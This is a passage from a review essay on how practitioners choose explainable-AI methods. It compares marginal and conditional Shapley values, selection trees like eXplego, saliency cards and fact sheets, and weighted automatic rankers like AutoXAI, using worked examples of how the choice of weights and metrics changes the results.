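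All of these answers are correct. The fork in eXplego is a choice between two Shapley questions, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a classification of attribution methods, states explicitly. The marginal question is how the prediction would change if somebody forced a feature to its baseline value. Forcing the rent to its average changes nothing. The conditional question is how the expected prediction changes when somebody observes the feature. Somebody who learned only that the rent was 2 would raise their estimate of the output from 0 to 1.6.

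### Which question to ask

Researchers have argued for years about whether to use the conditional or the marginal version. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warned that assuming independent features "may give very wrong explanations", and developed a way to estimate the conditional version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal version was conceptually right and that attempts to improve SHAP by making it conditional were flawed. Jullum and Løland later helped to build eXplego, which offers both versions.

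The main complaint about marginal values is that they rely on the model's output for cases that could hardly exist. In the example, people with a rent of 2 have an average income of 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The marginal version also combines that rent with an income of −2, which is six standard deviations below the average. This is harmless for a model that ignores rent, but a complicated model may give erratic outputs for cases unlike any in its training data.

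Critics object that conditional values give credit to features the model does not use. Rozenfeld adds a causal argument, which fits the numbers in the example. If income influences rent, a causal version of the Shapley value gives (2, 0). If rent influences income, it gives (0.4, 1.6). The conditional values, (1.2, 0.8), are the average of the two. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation in both directions at once, and that nobody should use it on correlated features.

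This is a good reason not to tell an applicant that a lower rent would change the score. But it does not make 0.8 wrong as a measure of how much the rent reveals about the output, which is sometimes what people need to know. For example, a bank that leaves a protected characteristic out of its model might worry that other features stand in for it. The marginal value of the missing characteristic would always be zero, while its conditional value could reveal its connection to the output.

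*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argued that the choice depends on the application, and gave an example of each kind. In the first, they trained a model on LendingClub loans and ranked each applicant's features by both versions. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in order of rank, and measured how much the predicted risk of default fell. The risk fell far more with the marginal ranking. This was nearly inevitable because the model was linear in the log odds, where a feature's marginal value is exactly the change from setting it to its average. For that reason, and because no real applicants took part, the experiment illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

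The second example used gene measurements from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response from them, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also assigned importance to genes that the model had dropped. That helps a biologist looking for genes to investigate, but it would hinder a developer looking for a bug. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a model that might depend on either weight or body mass index, where only the marginal version can show which one the model uses.

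eXplego does not offer some options, such as the version of Shapley values introduced in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which uses what is known about how the features influence each other. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) describes the choice between marginal and conditional values as "not a settled matter".

### Whether users can answer it

Developers who need the tree are unlikely to know already how to treat feature dependence, so the wording of its answers matters a lot. The two answers in the eXplego paper are "Obey data distribution" and "Ignore feature dependence", and this wording favours the first by making the second sound careless. Jullum's lecture likewise calls it "crucial" to acknowledge feature dependence. Yet a developer who wants to know which features the model uses should pick "Ignore feature dependence". It might be better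 to ask whether the user wants to know what the model relies on or what would help someone guess its output.

The developer could also choose the right method and then compute the wrong values. Jullum notes that the standard SHAP library for Python ignores feature dependence, so someone who reached the leaf for conditional values but used that library would get marginal values instead. The links to software on each leaf should help, but conditional values are harder to estimate and take more computation. Many practitioners choose methods for convenience, so some would probably still use the library they already knew.

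There is a little evidence about which version people find easier to understand. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) had analysts rate several kinds of Shapley values, and they found the clearest to be the kind that fills in every missing feature independently. In the income example, that kind would give (2, 0), like the marginal version. But the clearest version may not be the most suitable, because an analyst could find (2, 0) clear and still need to know about the 0.8.

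The chance of a mistake also grows with each question along a path. If a user has a 90% chance of answering each question as an expert would, and mistakes are independent, the user reaches the expert's leaf after five questions only 59% of the time. The 90% is made up, but a consistency test with several developers could provide a real figure.

Jullum and colleagues report no such exercise, nor any other user test. They justify each method's place in the tree by how the method works, which supports the tree's logic but not its usefulness. No later test appears to have followed. A record of Norwegian Computing Center's *eXplego* repository gives version 1.0.3, from December 2023, as the latest, and shows no feedback submitted through the issue page that the developers had set up for it. (People can use the website without ever visiting the repository, so this says little about how many do.)

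A tree also goes out of date. Jullum and colleagues pointed out that theirs had no question about feature dependence for whole-model explanations, because SAGE lacked a conditional counterpart. They saw this as a benefit of the tool because it exposed a gap in the available methods. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* now lists a software package, xplainfi, that implements both marginal and conditional SAGE, so the tree could have a 14th leaf.

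### Where NAV's own project went beyond the tree

In their September 2023 talk *eXplego*, Løland and Prabhu (2023) described a NAV model that predicts how long a person's sick leave will last. Caseworkers could use it to decide which absences are likely to be long enough to need a meeting. The data scientist's first difficulty was that the features depended on each other. Some were also quite technical, and there were too many to show to a caseworker. The solution was to group related features and give each group a single Shapley value.

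Grouping is not among the tree's answers, although it made the explanation short enough to use. The shorter explanation was not necessarily convincing. In the slides, a caseworker asks why the model stressed something that the caseworker would not have.

A lawyer raises a more serious objection in the same slides. A review of methods for explaining single predictions, including counterfactuals, indicated that they do not satisfy the duty to give reasons under Norway's Public Administration Act, and recommended simpler models for automated decisions. eXplego cannot lead a user to that recommendation because it covers only post hoc methods. Jullum and colleagues do state that the tool leaves out legal compliance, privacy and the context of use, and Løland and Prabhu recommend it as a good start.

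### A guide for health care that begins with the model

*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) proposes a three-step guide that does cover the choice of model. The first step is to decide how important explainability is compared with predictive performance. The guide recommends using the most accurate model and skipping the explanation if explainability is unimportant, and using a readable model if it is very important. The paper's example of the benefit of readability is a model of pneumonia risk that researchers could read, which let them spot and correct the false pattern that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

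If explainability is only somewhat important, the second step is to test whether a complex model performs better. If it does not, the readable model is again the better choice. The home-equity lender in IBM's tutorial would probably stop here, since a readable model was right about as often as the neural network. With eXplego, the same lender would start from the neural network and look for a way to explain it.

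The third step applies when the complex model is clearly better. The developer decides whether fidelity (here, faithfulness) matters more than how easy the explanation is to understand. When the purpose is to check the model or learn something new from it, Markus and colleagues recommend putting fidelity first and suggest a model-based explanation (a simpler model that imitates the original). When the purpose is to justify a decision to a colleague or patient, they recommend attribution scores or examples, which are shorter.

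The reasoning behind this last step has a gap. Markus and colleagues divide fidelity into completeness, meaning that the explanation contains enough information to compute an output for any input, and soundness, meaning that it is true to the model. They prefer model-based explanations because these are complete by definition. But an imitation can compute an output for every patient and still differ from the model's output for many of them. Soundness would rule this out, and the paper says developers have to measure it for both imitations and attribution scores.

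The guide also recommends only classes of method, so a hospital that reached "attribution or examples" would still have to choose between SHAP, ICE, counterfactuals and others. It could then use eXplego, but the two schemes group methods differently. Markus and colleagues count LIME as a model-based explanation and SHAP as attribution, so a developer who puts fidelity first ends up in the class that contains LIME. In eXplego, the choice between LIME and SHAP depends on whether the user is interested in changing or observing features, while IBM's tree does not distinguish between them. Developers could get different advice about the two most popular tools depending on which tree they use.

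Markus and colleagues based the guide on a review of the literature, and describe it as a proposal that still needs evaluation in practice.

### Trees built from interviews

The next two trees drew on interviews as well as the literature. For *Post-hoc vs ante-hoc explanations* (2024), Retzlaff and colleagues interviewed five experienced data scientists and built a tree for choosing between six common tools. The tree covers both post hoc methods and "ante-hoc" ones, which are readable from the start, and divides them by their trade-offs. It can therefore lead a developer to a readable model, as the health-care guide can, and it also identifies a specific tool.

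The interviews also served to assess how practical the six methods are. Five experts can point out an impractical branch, but their opinions don't show whether other people choose better with the tree. Experienced data scientists may also misjudge which questions would confuse a beginner.

Haas, Weiher and colleagues (2026) addressed that problem more directly in *Navigating the XAI Forest*. They interviewed both experts on explanation methods and AI developers with no experience of them, the people most likely to need help. They derived requirements and design principles from the interviews and a literature review, then built an interactive tree whose branches reflect both the task and its context. They demonstrated the prototype on several use cases and had end users try it in a task-based scenario.

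Only one of the four trees has a reported test in which end users worked through tasks. Haas and colleagues conclude from this test that the tool guides selection effectively and is accessible to non-experts. Their abstract does not give the number of participants, the tasks or the measures, and it mentions no comparison with people who chose without the tool. The result is therefore evidence that the tool is usable, but not that it helps people make better choices.

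## Saliency cards and other method documentation

The branches of a decision tree reflect its designers' judgements about each method. Another way to help people choose is to publish facts about each method in a standard form and let users weigh them. This would supply the information that the Utrecht checklist lacks.

Saliency cards document methods that produce saliency maps. A saliency map is a set of feature-attribution scores for one input. For images, the features are usually pixels and the map is a heatmap. In *Beyond Faithfulness*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) described these methods by nine attributes and proposed a card for each method. The 2023 version, retitled *Saliency Cards*, has ten attributes and compares 11 methods, including SHAP and LIME.

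The researchers, most of them at MIT, argue that faithfulness is too coarse a standard for choosing a method. They say a saliency map that people can read has to leave out most of what the model does, just as an accuracy figure leaves out most of how it performs, so they prefer to ask what each method leaves out. This is reasonable, but a map can also misrepresent the model, and simplicity doesn't make up for that. Several of the attributes they propose are narrower tests of faithfulness.

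| Attribute | What it describes |
|---|---|
| *How the method works* | |
| Determinism | Whether repeated runs give the same map |
| Hyperparameter dependence | How many settings the user must choose, and how much they matter |
| Model agnosticism | Whether the method works on any model or needs access to its internals |
| Computational efficiency | How long a map takes to compute |
| Semantic directness | How easily users can understand what the scores represent |
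| *What the map responds to* | |
| Input sensitivity | Whether the map reflects how the model reacts to changes in the input |
| Label sensitivity | Whether the map changes when the labels in the training data change |
| Model sensitivity | Whether the map changes when the model's parameters do |
| *How people see the map* | |
| Minimality | How few features get a significant score |
| Perceptual correspondence | Whether viewers see a strong pattern only when the model is confident |

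Users often have to give up one attribute to get another. LIME works on any model, but it relies on random samples, so two runs on the same photograph of a skin lesion can highlight different areas. A dermatologist who saw only one run would not know that the result could vary. Guided backpropagation, which traces only the positive influences through a neural network, is sensitive to the input but not to the model, so it could help someone compare two images but would be a poor choice for checking what further training had changed.

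### A card for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a saliency method for neural networks. The user picks a baseline input that is supposed to contain no information, such as an all-black image. The method moves from the baseline to the real image in small steps. At each step it computes every pixel's gradient, or how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. A pixel's score is its average gradient along the path, multiplied by the difference between its real and baseline values.

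A short card, based on the comparisons by Boggust and colleagues, might look like this:

| Attribute | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Determinism | Deterministic, unless the baseline is random |
| Hyperparameter dependence | The user sets the baseline and how to approximate the path |
| Model agnosticism | Needs a differentiable model and access to its gradients |
| Computational efficiency | Around 0.1 seconds for one image |
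| Semantic directness | Scores are gradients accumulated between the baseline and the input |
| Input sensitivity | More thoroughly tested than Grad-CAM, a popular alternative |
| Perceptual correspondence | With a black baseline, can show a pattern even on an untrained model |

For the remaining attributes, a card summarises published tests.

The entry on hyperparameters matters most for X-rays. An all-zero baseline is common, and black pixels also have the value zero. A fracture often appears as a black line in the bone, so its pixels match the baseline, and the last step of the calculation multiplies their gradients by zero.

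A hypothetical model with a two-pixel input shows the effect. It detects fractures by subtracting the brightness of a pixel on the dark fracture line from the brightness of a pixel on the bone beside it. The line pixel has brightness 0 and the bone pixel has brightness 0.9, so the model outputs 0.9.

| Pixel | Gradient | Score with black baseline | Score with white baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark line | −1 | 0 | 1.0 |
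| Bone | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

The model depends equally on both pixels, yet with a black baseline the fracture gets a score of zero. A standard requirement for attribution methods is that the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for the baseline. Both columns meet this requirement, since each adds up to 0.9 and the model outputs 0 for either baseline. A user who relied on that check would not notice the problem, but with a card that lists the baseline as an important setting, they would at least know to examine it.

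### What the nine interviews showed

The paper lists nine participants in its study, ranging from a radiologist to developers of saliency methods, although MIT News reported eight domain experts. The interviewers defined each attribute and gave an example. Eight participants saw examples from everyday photographs, skin lesions, handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The radiologist, who was new to machine learning, saw only chest X-rays and discussed five of the attributes.

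Six of the eight participants who discussed model sensitivity considered it essential, more than for any other attribute. Five considered input sensitivity essential, and five considered label sensitivity essential. However, one participant rated model sensitivity unimportant, and two rated input sensitivity unimportant. Participants also disagreed about computational efficiency, which five of the nine called unimportant and two prioritized.

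The participant who dismissed model sensitivity was a developer of saliency methods who doubted that the existing tests measure it properly. A common test scrambles one layer of a neural network and checks whether the saliency map changes. If the layer was redundant, the model behaves as before, so a good method could produce the same map and fail the test.

The radiologist gave the most surprising answers, rating both minimality and semantic directness unimportant, although researchers usually assume that lay users want clean maps and scores that are easy to understand. In the 2022 version, which drew on interviews with three radiologists, Boggust and colleagues explained that radiologists are used to noise in scans and may see its absence as unwarranted certainty. They also read MRI scans without knowing much of the physics. But they were not used to a machine that could give a different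 result on a second run.

From this, the 2022 paper concluded that vanilla gradients, a noisy but deterministic method that scores each pixel by its gradient, might suit radiology better than LIME. A designer guessing at radiologists' needs would probably have chosen a different method. But nobody checked whether radiologists make better diagnoses with vanilla gradients.

The interviews provide evidence that the cards are usable. MIT News reported that all participants found the descriptions helpful for prioritising attributes and comparing methods, and that some had previously chosen methods by popularity because they could not keep up with the research. The disagreements also suggest that no single ranking of methods would suit everyone. However, the study had no comparison group that chose without cards and no independent standard for judging whether a choice was suitable, so it does not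 support the paper's stronger conclusion that cards let users select an appropriate method.

### Gaps that the cards expose

Comparing methods side by side also shows which combinations of properties none of them offers. Boggust and colleagues say that none of the methods they surveyed is both computationally efficient and usable on any model, because model-agnostic methods usually have to run the model many times on altered inputs. Two of their participants wanted both properties and would have to give one up.

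Their own measurements only partly support this. They timed each method on one image with the same neural network and rounded to the nearest power of ten. LIME and the model-agnostic version of SHAP took around 10 seconds, and vanilla gradients took around 0.01. But RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the model's confidence changes, took around 0.1 seconds, about as long as integrated gradients, even though it needs no access to the model's internals. Either the gap is narrower than the paper says or the RISE timing is wrong, which is possible because RISE has to process many masked images.

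The cards also expose gaps in testing. Few of the 33 evaluations the paper summarises address perceptual correspondence, perhaps because measuring it requires studies with people. Most evaluations cover only some of the methods, and participants found it hard to compare two methods that had undergone different tests. This is a serious limitation because the cards are meant for comparing methods.

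### The broader fact sheets

Saliency cards cover only one family of explanations. They could help Floryn, the business lender, choose between SHAP and LIME, but not between either of those and Anchors, which returns a rule. An earlier proposal covers all explanation methods. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, list 36 requirements in five groups:

- nine functional requirements, such as which models and data a method can handle
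- ten operational ones, such as the intended audience and the form of the explanation
- eleven on usability, including soundness (faithfulness to the model) and actionability
- four on safety
- two on validation, covering user studies and synthetic experiments.

The safety group has no counterpart in the saliency cards. It covers what an explanation reveals about the model or its training data, and whether somebody could use the explanation to game the system. Answering these questions would identify the risk raised by the practitioner who worked on car-insurance fraud.

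Sokol and Flach completed a sheet for LIME, in which they note that its explanations have no direct actionable interpretation. A bank that wanted to tell rejected applicants what to change could therefore rule LIME out. They also describe the algorithm separately from the software. For tabular data, the standard implementation sorts values into bins and then samples from them, so the samples resemble the whole dataset more than the neighbourhood of the case being explained. The software compensates by giving nearby samples more weight. Converting the bins back into values adds another source of randomness.

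Other entries are less useful for choosing. LIME's soundness entry is advice to measure the error of its simplified model around the case being explained, around the nearest decision boundary and across the whole dataset. This is good advice, but a developer can't use it to choose between LIME and SHAP without running both. Each sheet also has 36 entries, which is a lot to read for every candidate method. Sokol and Flach let readers use as much or as little of a sheet as they want. They report no test of whether the sheets help people choose better.

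### From users to properties to methods

Users of cards and fact sheets still have to work out which properties they need. In *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023) try to provide a way to do this with what they call a mapping function, which consists of two tables based on a literature review. A journal version of the paper followed in June 2025.

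The preprint's first table matches users and their goals to the properties they need. The users are stakeholders (such as banks and hospitals), experts (in AI or in the subject) and non-experts. A rejected loan applicant, for example, is a non-expert who wants to change the outcome and needs all six properties in the table: plausible suggestions, few changes, speed, respect for causal relations, closeness to realistic data, and independence from the type of model. A developer who is debugging needs only four, because speed and few changes matter less.

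The second table lists users, goals and properties for ten methods. Counterfactual explanations are the only method with all six properties, so the table gives the applicant a sensible answer. It gives the developer little guidance, because it marks every method as suitable for all three groups of users and lists the same six goals for nine of the ten. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the table shows what each method can do but not which method does it best. They mark each method's main user in bold, and their text distinguishes more between methods, for instance by recommending SHAP for people with some knowledge of AI.

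A bigger problem is that some properties in the second table are desired rather than actual. The table lists causality for LIME, but according to the text, LIME does not consider causality. A user who needs causal information and matches the two tables would therefore find LIME suitable. The table also lists changing the outcome among LIME's goals, although LIME is less suitable for this according to both the text and the fact sheet. LIME explains only single predictions according to the fact sheet, but whole models as well according to the mapping. Hashemi and colleagues did not test the mapping with users.

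### Whether a method's properties carry over

All three forms of documentation describe a method once, for use on many models. This works for properties that follow from the algorithm, such as integrated gradients' need for gradients and LIME's use of sampling. Properties that researchers have to measure are less likely to hold from one model to another.

A saliency card would describe LIME as non-deterministic, but whether this matters depends on the model being explained. Suppose a simplified version of LIME explains a model with one feature by drawing a straight line through two randomly sampled points. If the model is f(x) = 3x, every pair of points gives a slope of 3, so the randomness has no effect. If the model is f(x) = x² and the case to explain is x = 1, samples at 0.9 and 1.1 give a slope of 2.0, but samples at 1.0 and 1.4 give 2.4.

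Hashemi and colleagues summarise experiments that support the same conclusion. In one, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for linear models but much less stable ones for nonlinear models. SHAP was generally more stable than LIME, though this depended on the dataset. In another, which compared methods on image classifiers, layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the layers of a neural network, did very well on accurate models but was less reliable on less accurate ones. LIME varied even more, while Grad-CAM remained reliable even when the model fitted the data poorly. Developers most need explanations when a model performs badly, so those who chose layer-wise relevance propagation for its results on a good model could get unreliable explanations when debugging a bad one.

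The relative speed of methods also varies. In one comparison on tabular data, SHAP took 108 seconds and LIME took 22, but in the saliency-card timings on an image, LIME and the model-agnostic version of SHAP had run times of the same order of magnitude. The implementations may differ, so these results are only roughly comparable, but Boggust and colleagues expect relative speeds to depend on the software, settings, model and type of data.

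This evidence covers only a few methods and mostly concerns stability, so it does not show how often changing the model would reverse a choice of method. It is enough to show that a measured entry on a card is a reason to try a method but does not guarantee how well it will perform. Sokol and Flach warned in 2019 that a method can lose its theoretical properties in a particular implementation, application or dataset. One participant in the saliency-card study wanted more than general results for the same reason: "I want to see the metrics on that specific use case." Participants suggested generating cards from a user's own model and data, which would require computing the scores again for each project.

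## Automatic ranking by computed quality scores

A program can treat the choice of interpretability method as an optimisation problem, scoring each candidate on several criteria, weighting the criteria by importance and picking the method with the highest total. The user then doesn't have to read long fact sheets or answer questions about feature dependence. But somebody still has to choose the criteria and the weights, and either choice can change which method the program picks.

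### AutoXAI

*Why Should I Choose You?* (Cugny, Aligon and colleagues, 2022) introduced AutoXAI, an early program of this kind. The user supplies a dataset and a trained model, then picks a question from a list (such as why the model made a particular prediction) and a form of explanation (such as feature scores). AutoXAI discards the methods and quality measures that do not fit these choices. The user then gives each remaining measure a weight. The default is 1, and a weight of 0 removes the measure from the calculation.

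In the main example, a hypothetical doctor wants to know how a patient's measurements affect a neural network's forecast of diabetes progression. The data cover 442 patients and ten features. The candidate methods are LIME and Kernel SHAP, the model-agnostic version of SHAP. A hypothetical data scientist gives stability a weight of 1, faithfulness 2 and brevity 0.5.

Brevity is the number of features in the explanation. The measure of stability, for a patient x, is

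L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over patients x′ close to x,

where e(x) is the list of attribution scores. A high value means that a small change in the measurements can change the explanation a lot. The measure of faithfulness, called infidelity, is

INFD = E[(I · e(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²],

where I is a small random change to the input and E is the average over many such changes. The first term is the change in output that the scores imply, and the second is the change that the model f produces. A faithful explanation has a low infidelity.

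AutoXAI rescales the results so that higher is better and no measure dominates because of its units. It then combines them:

A(m, h) = (1/c) × Σ w_q × s_q(m, h),

where m is the method, h its settings, c the number of qualities, w_q the weight of quality q and s_q the rescaled score. For each method, AutoXAI searches for the settings that maximise A. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the score, tries the most promising ones and updates the model. The example used 25 rounds. The output is a ranking of methods with their settings, from which Cugny and colleagues show these six entries:

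| Method | Features shown | Stability | Faithfulness | Brevity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 1.351 | 1.023 |
| LIME | 3 | 0.703 | 0.991 | 0.745 | 1.019 |
| LIME | 5 | 0.682 | 1.068 | 0.139 | 0.963 |
| SHAP | 1 | 0.310 | −0.924 | 1.351 | −0.287 |
| SHAP | 3 | −0.319 | −0.975 | 0.745 | −0.633 |
| SHAP | 5 | 0.014 | −1.000 | 0.139 | −0.639 |

The first combined score is (1 × 0.727 + 2 × 0.833 + 0.5 × 1.351) / 3 = 1.023. It belongs to an explanation that names a single feature, which is probably too little for a doctor checking an unusual case. With the same scores, the three-feature version would rank first if the weight on brevity were between about 0.22 and 0.48, and the five-feature version would rank first below that range. Few people could explain why they chose a weight of 0.5 over 0.45, yet that difference changes which explanation ranks first.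 Cugny and colleagues recognise the problem and have the doctor look at explanations of different lengths before choosing. They also warn that a short explanation can hide a bias in the model.

LIME's lead over SHAP is much larger and comes mostly from faithfulness. Cugny and colleagues suggest that the neural network may make little use of relationships between features, which Shapley values are meant to capture. A simpler explanation is that the formula for infidelity favours scores that behave like slopes. Suppose a model is f(x) = 3x, the average input is 0, and we want to explain the case x = 2. The slope is 3 and the Shapley value is 6, since the output is 6 above average. If x changes by 0.1, the output changes by 0.3. Multiplying the change in x by the slope gives 0.3, but multiplying it by the Shapley value gives 0.6, so the Shapley value gets a worse infidelity score although it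 is correct. LIME's scores are the weights of a local linear model, which makes them closer to slopes, so the choice of metric may explain part of LIME's lead.

LIME did not win everywhere. On a second diabetes dataset, it came first with one or three features, but SHAP was ahead with five.

Computing the scores can be slow. Measuring LIME's stability took 488 seconds on a laptop, but stopping early and reusing intermediate results cut this to 1.2 seconds with a similar score. Cugny and colleagues left tests with real users for future work.

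### How a weight decides the winner

A smaller example shows how much depends on the weights. Method A scores 0.9 on faithfulness and 0.4 on stability, while method B scores 0.6 and 0.8. If faithfulness has weight w and stability has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

- A: 0.9w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.5w
- B: 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 0.2w

Method A wins only if 0.7w > 0.4, so the weight on faithfulness, w, must exceed 4/7, or about 0.57. Two users can both think faithfulness matters somewhat more than stability and still get different methods. A user who rates the importance of faithfulness at 5 and stability at 4 gives faithfulness a weight of 0.56 and gets method B, while one who rates them 6 and 4 gives it a weight of 0.60 and gets method A.

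Rescaling the scores also moves the threshold. If the program divides each score by the best score on that criterion, A ranks first only if the weight is above 0.60. If it sets the best score to 1 and the worst to 0, the weight only has to be above 0.50. A user with a weight of 0.55 would therefore get A or B depending on the rescaling method, which most users would never see.

### Filtering, weighting and combining ten rankings

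In December 2025, researchers at the Technical University of Košice published *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* in *Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction*. The paper describes a tool with two phases. The first filters a list of 113 post hoc methods by hard requirements: whether the explanation is local or global, which models and data the method handles, whether the task is classification or regression, and what form the output takes. The researchers started from a published list of 249 methods and kept those with available code.

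The second phase ranks the remaining methods using a table of quality scores that the user uploads, whereas AutoXAI computes the scores itself. The scores can come from published benchmarks, the user's own experiments or human ratings. Users can therefore rank methods by any criterion, but the tool cannot rank a method that has no scores. Each of the three demonstrations compares only three or four methods.

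The user can set the weights in three ways. The simplest is to rate each criterion from 1 to 10.

The second is pairwise comparison, using the analytic hierarchy process. The user judges how much more important one criterion is than another, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The program puts the judgements in a matrix M and finds the weights w that satisfy Mw = λw, where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. With two criteria and a judgement of a, the weights are a/(a + 1) and 1/(a + 1). In the example of methods A and B, a judgement of 1 gives faithfulness a weight of 1/2, so B ranks first, and a judgement of 2 gives it 2/3, so A ranks first. With three or more criteria, the program can also check whether the judgements are consistent. For example, a user who judges trust three times as important as clarity, and clarity three times as important as speed, should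 judge trust nine times as important as speed.

The third option, CRITIC, derives the weights from the scores themselves. A criterion gets more weight if the candidates' scores on it vary widely and if it correlates weakly with the other criteria. In the standard formula, criterion j gets a weight proportional to

σ_j × Σ (1 − r_jk), summed over the other criteria k,

where σ_j is the standard deviation of its scores and r_jk is its correlation with criterion k. The paper describes CRITIC as objective because nobody has to state a preference.

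Suppose three methods score 1, 0.5 and 0 on one test of faithfulness and the same on a second test, but 0.5, 0 and 1 on a third. The scores vary equally on all three tests. The first two tests correlate perfectly, and the third has a correlation of −0.5 with each of them, so CRITIC gives the first two a weight of 1/4 each and the third 1/2. This is sensible if the third test measures something the others miss, but if it is just unreliable, half the weight goes to noise.

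The tool then ranks the methods with ten different formulas. One is the weighted sum, where a strength can offset any weakness. Another, TOPSIS, favours the method closest to an ideal candidate with the best score on every criterion and farthest from the worst possible one. VIKOR also penalises a method for its largest single shortfall. The tool merges the ten rankings by Borda count. Among n methods, first place in a ranking earns n − 1 points, second place n − 2, and last place none, so a method's total is

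Borda(m) = Σ (n − rank of m), summed over the ten rankings.

Using ten formulas protects the user from the quirks of any one of them. But they all use the same scores and weights, so their agreement is not evidence that the scores measure the right things.

### The three use cases

| Use case | Source of scores | Weights | Borda points | First in sensitivity tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting hateful images | Ratings by 70 people aged 18–22 | Pairwise | LIME 20, SHAP 10, Grad-CAM 0 | LIME, 98.5% |
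| Predicting diabetes | Published benchmark | CRITIC | Tree SHAP 19, Kernel SHAP 6, LIME 5 | Tree SHAP, 94.3% |
| Classifying loan applicants | Published study, 23 metrics | CRITIC | SHAP 29, LIME 20, SmoothGrad 9, integrated gradients 2 | LIME, 81.5% |

In the first case, an imagined moderation team filters for model-agnostic methods and then compares LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM. The paper classifies Grad-CAM as model-specific, so a strict filter would have removed it. The pairwise comparison gave trustworthiness a weight of 0.476 and understandability 0.234. All ten formulas produced the same ranking.

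In the second case, an imagined doctor wants to explain a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) and lets CRITIC set the weights. CRITIC gave interactivity a weight of zero because all three candidates scored the same on it. That makes sense for choosing among them, but a doctor who needed an interactive explanation might have to look beyond them.

The sensitivity tests add δ, between −0.40 and +0.40, to every weight and rescale the weights to sum to 1. Using 20 values of δ with each of ten formulas gives 200 tests. In the first case, the changes can cut the weight on trustworthiness from 0.476 to about 0.07, and LIME still nearly always ranks first. LIME probably had the best ratings on most of the five questions, in which case the weights hardly mattered.

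The third case is more awkward, because SHAP won with the original weights but LIME came first in 81.5% of the tests. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* concludes that LIME is the more robust choice. The weights in its appendix suggest a different reading. They fit the formula

new w_i = |w_i + δ| / Σ |w_j + δ|.

With 23 criteria, the average weight is 0.043, so adding 0.40 to each makes them almost equal. The original weights ranged from about 0.025 to 0.105, but at δ = +0.40 they range from 0.042 to 0.050. At δ = −0.40 their order reverses, so the most important criterion becomes the least important. In most of the tests, therefore, all the criteria count about equally, and LIME ranks first when they do. In the 20 tests with the smallest changes to the weights (δ = ±0.021), SHAP came first 18 times. A lender who believed in the original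 weights should choose SHAP, although those weights came from CRITIC and may not reflect anyone's priorities.

All of this is consistency evidence, and a method could do well in these tests without helping its audience. The 70 respondents in the first case said how useful they found each explanation, but they were not moderators, and nobody measured whether the explanations improved moderation. Nobody checked either whether doctors or loan applicants could do more with the top-ranked method than with the second-ranked one.

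### When metrics for the same quality disagree

There are many metrics for both faithfulness and stability, although each has had a single score so far. These metrics can give very different results. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) measured this disagreement using LATEC, a benchmark that covers 17 saliency methods and 20 metrics. Eleven of the metrics are for faithfulness, six for stability (which they call robustness) and three for complexity. They tested the methods on images, 3D scans and point clouds (sets of points that describe a 3D shape), with several models for each.

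LRP Attention works on transformers, a common type of neural network. On images, it ranked first of the 17 methods on three faithfulness metrics and last on another. Its average faithfulness rank of 7.5 makes it look slightly above average. Integrated gradients had a similar split on stability. It ranked first on two metrics, including a version of the ratio that AutoXAI uses, and between 11th and 13th on the other four.

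The effect on a combined score can be large. The table below shows each method's average rank on one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, weighted equally. A lower average is better.

| Faithfulness metric | Stability metric | Integrated gradients | LRP Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | Local Lipschitz estimate | (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 | (1 + 12) / 2 = 6.5 |
| Pixel flipping | Relative input stability | (10 + 11) / 2 = 10.5 | (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 |
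| Sufficiency | Local Lipschitz estimate | (13 + 1) / 2 = 7 | (17 + 12) / 2 = 14.5 |
| Sufficiency | Relative input stability | (13 + 11) / 2 = 12 | (17 + 4) / 2 = 10.5 |

Integrated gradients ranks first with one stability metric and LRP Attention ranks first with the other, regardless of the faithfulness metric. A user who entered only "stability" in the table of scores would not see this, even after varying the weights, because the sensitivity tests do not change the scores.

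Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agreed on a method's rank more than random rankings would. For four of the methods on images, including occlusion (hiding parts of the input and measuring the effect), the metrics did so in only about 27% of cases. For three others, including Kernel SHAP, they did so in a large majority of cases. The metrics therefore disagree more about some methods than others, and a single total doesn't show which ones.

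Metrics that agree can also mislead. The three complexity metrics agreed closely, but they ranked Grad-CAM and similar methods as complex even though their maps look simple, with one or two highlighted regions. Klein and colleagues attribute this to all three metrics treating each pixel separately, so scattered dots can count as simpler than one large patch. Adding more metrics of this kind would make the result more consistent but no closer to what people find easy to read.

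More encouragingly for anyone who relies on published scores, rankings usually carried over between datasets and models of the same kind, though much less well between images and point clouds. Expected Gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, was consistently among the best for faithfulness and stability. But it was last on all three complexity metrics for images, so whether it won a combined ranking would again depend on the weights.

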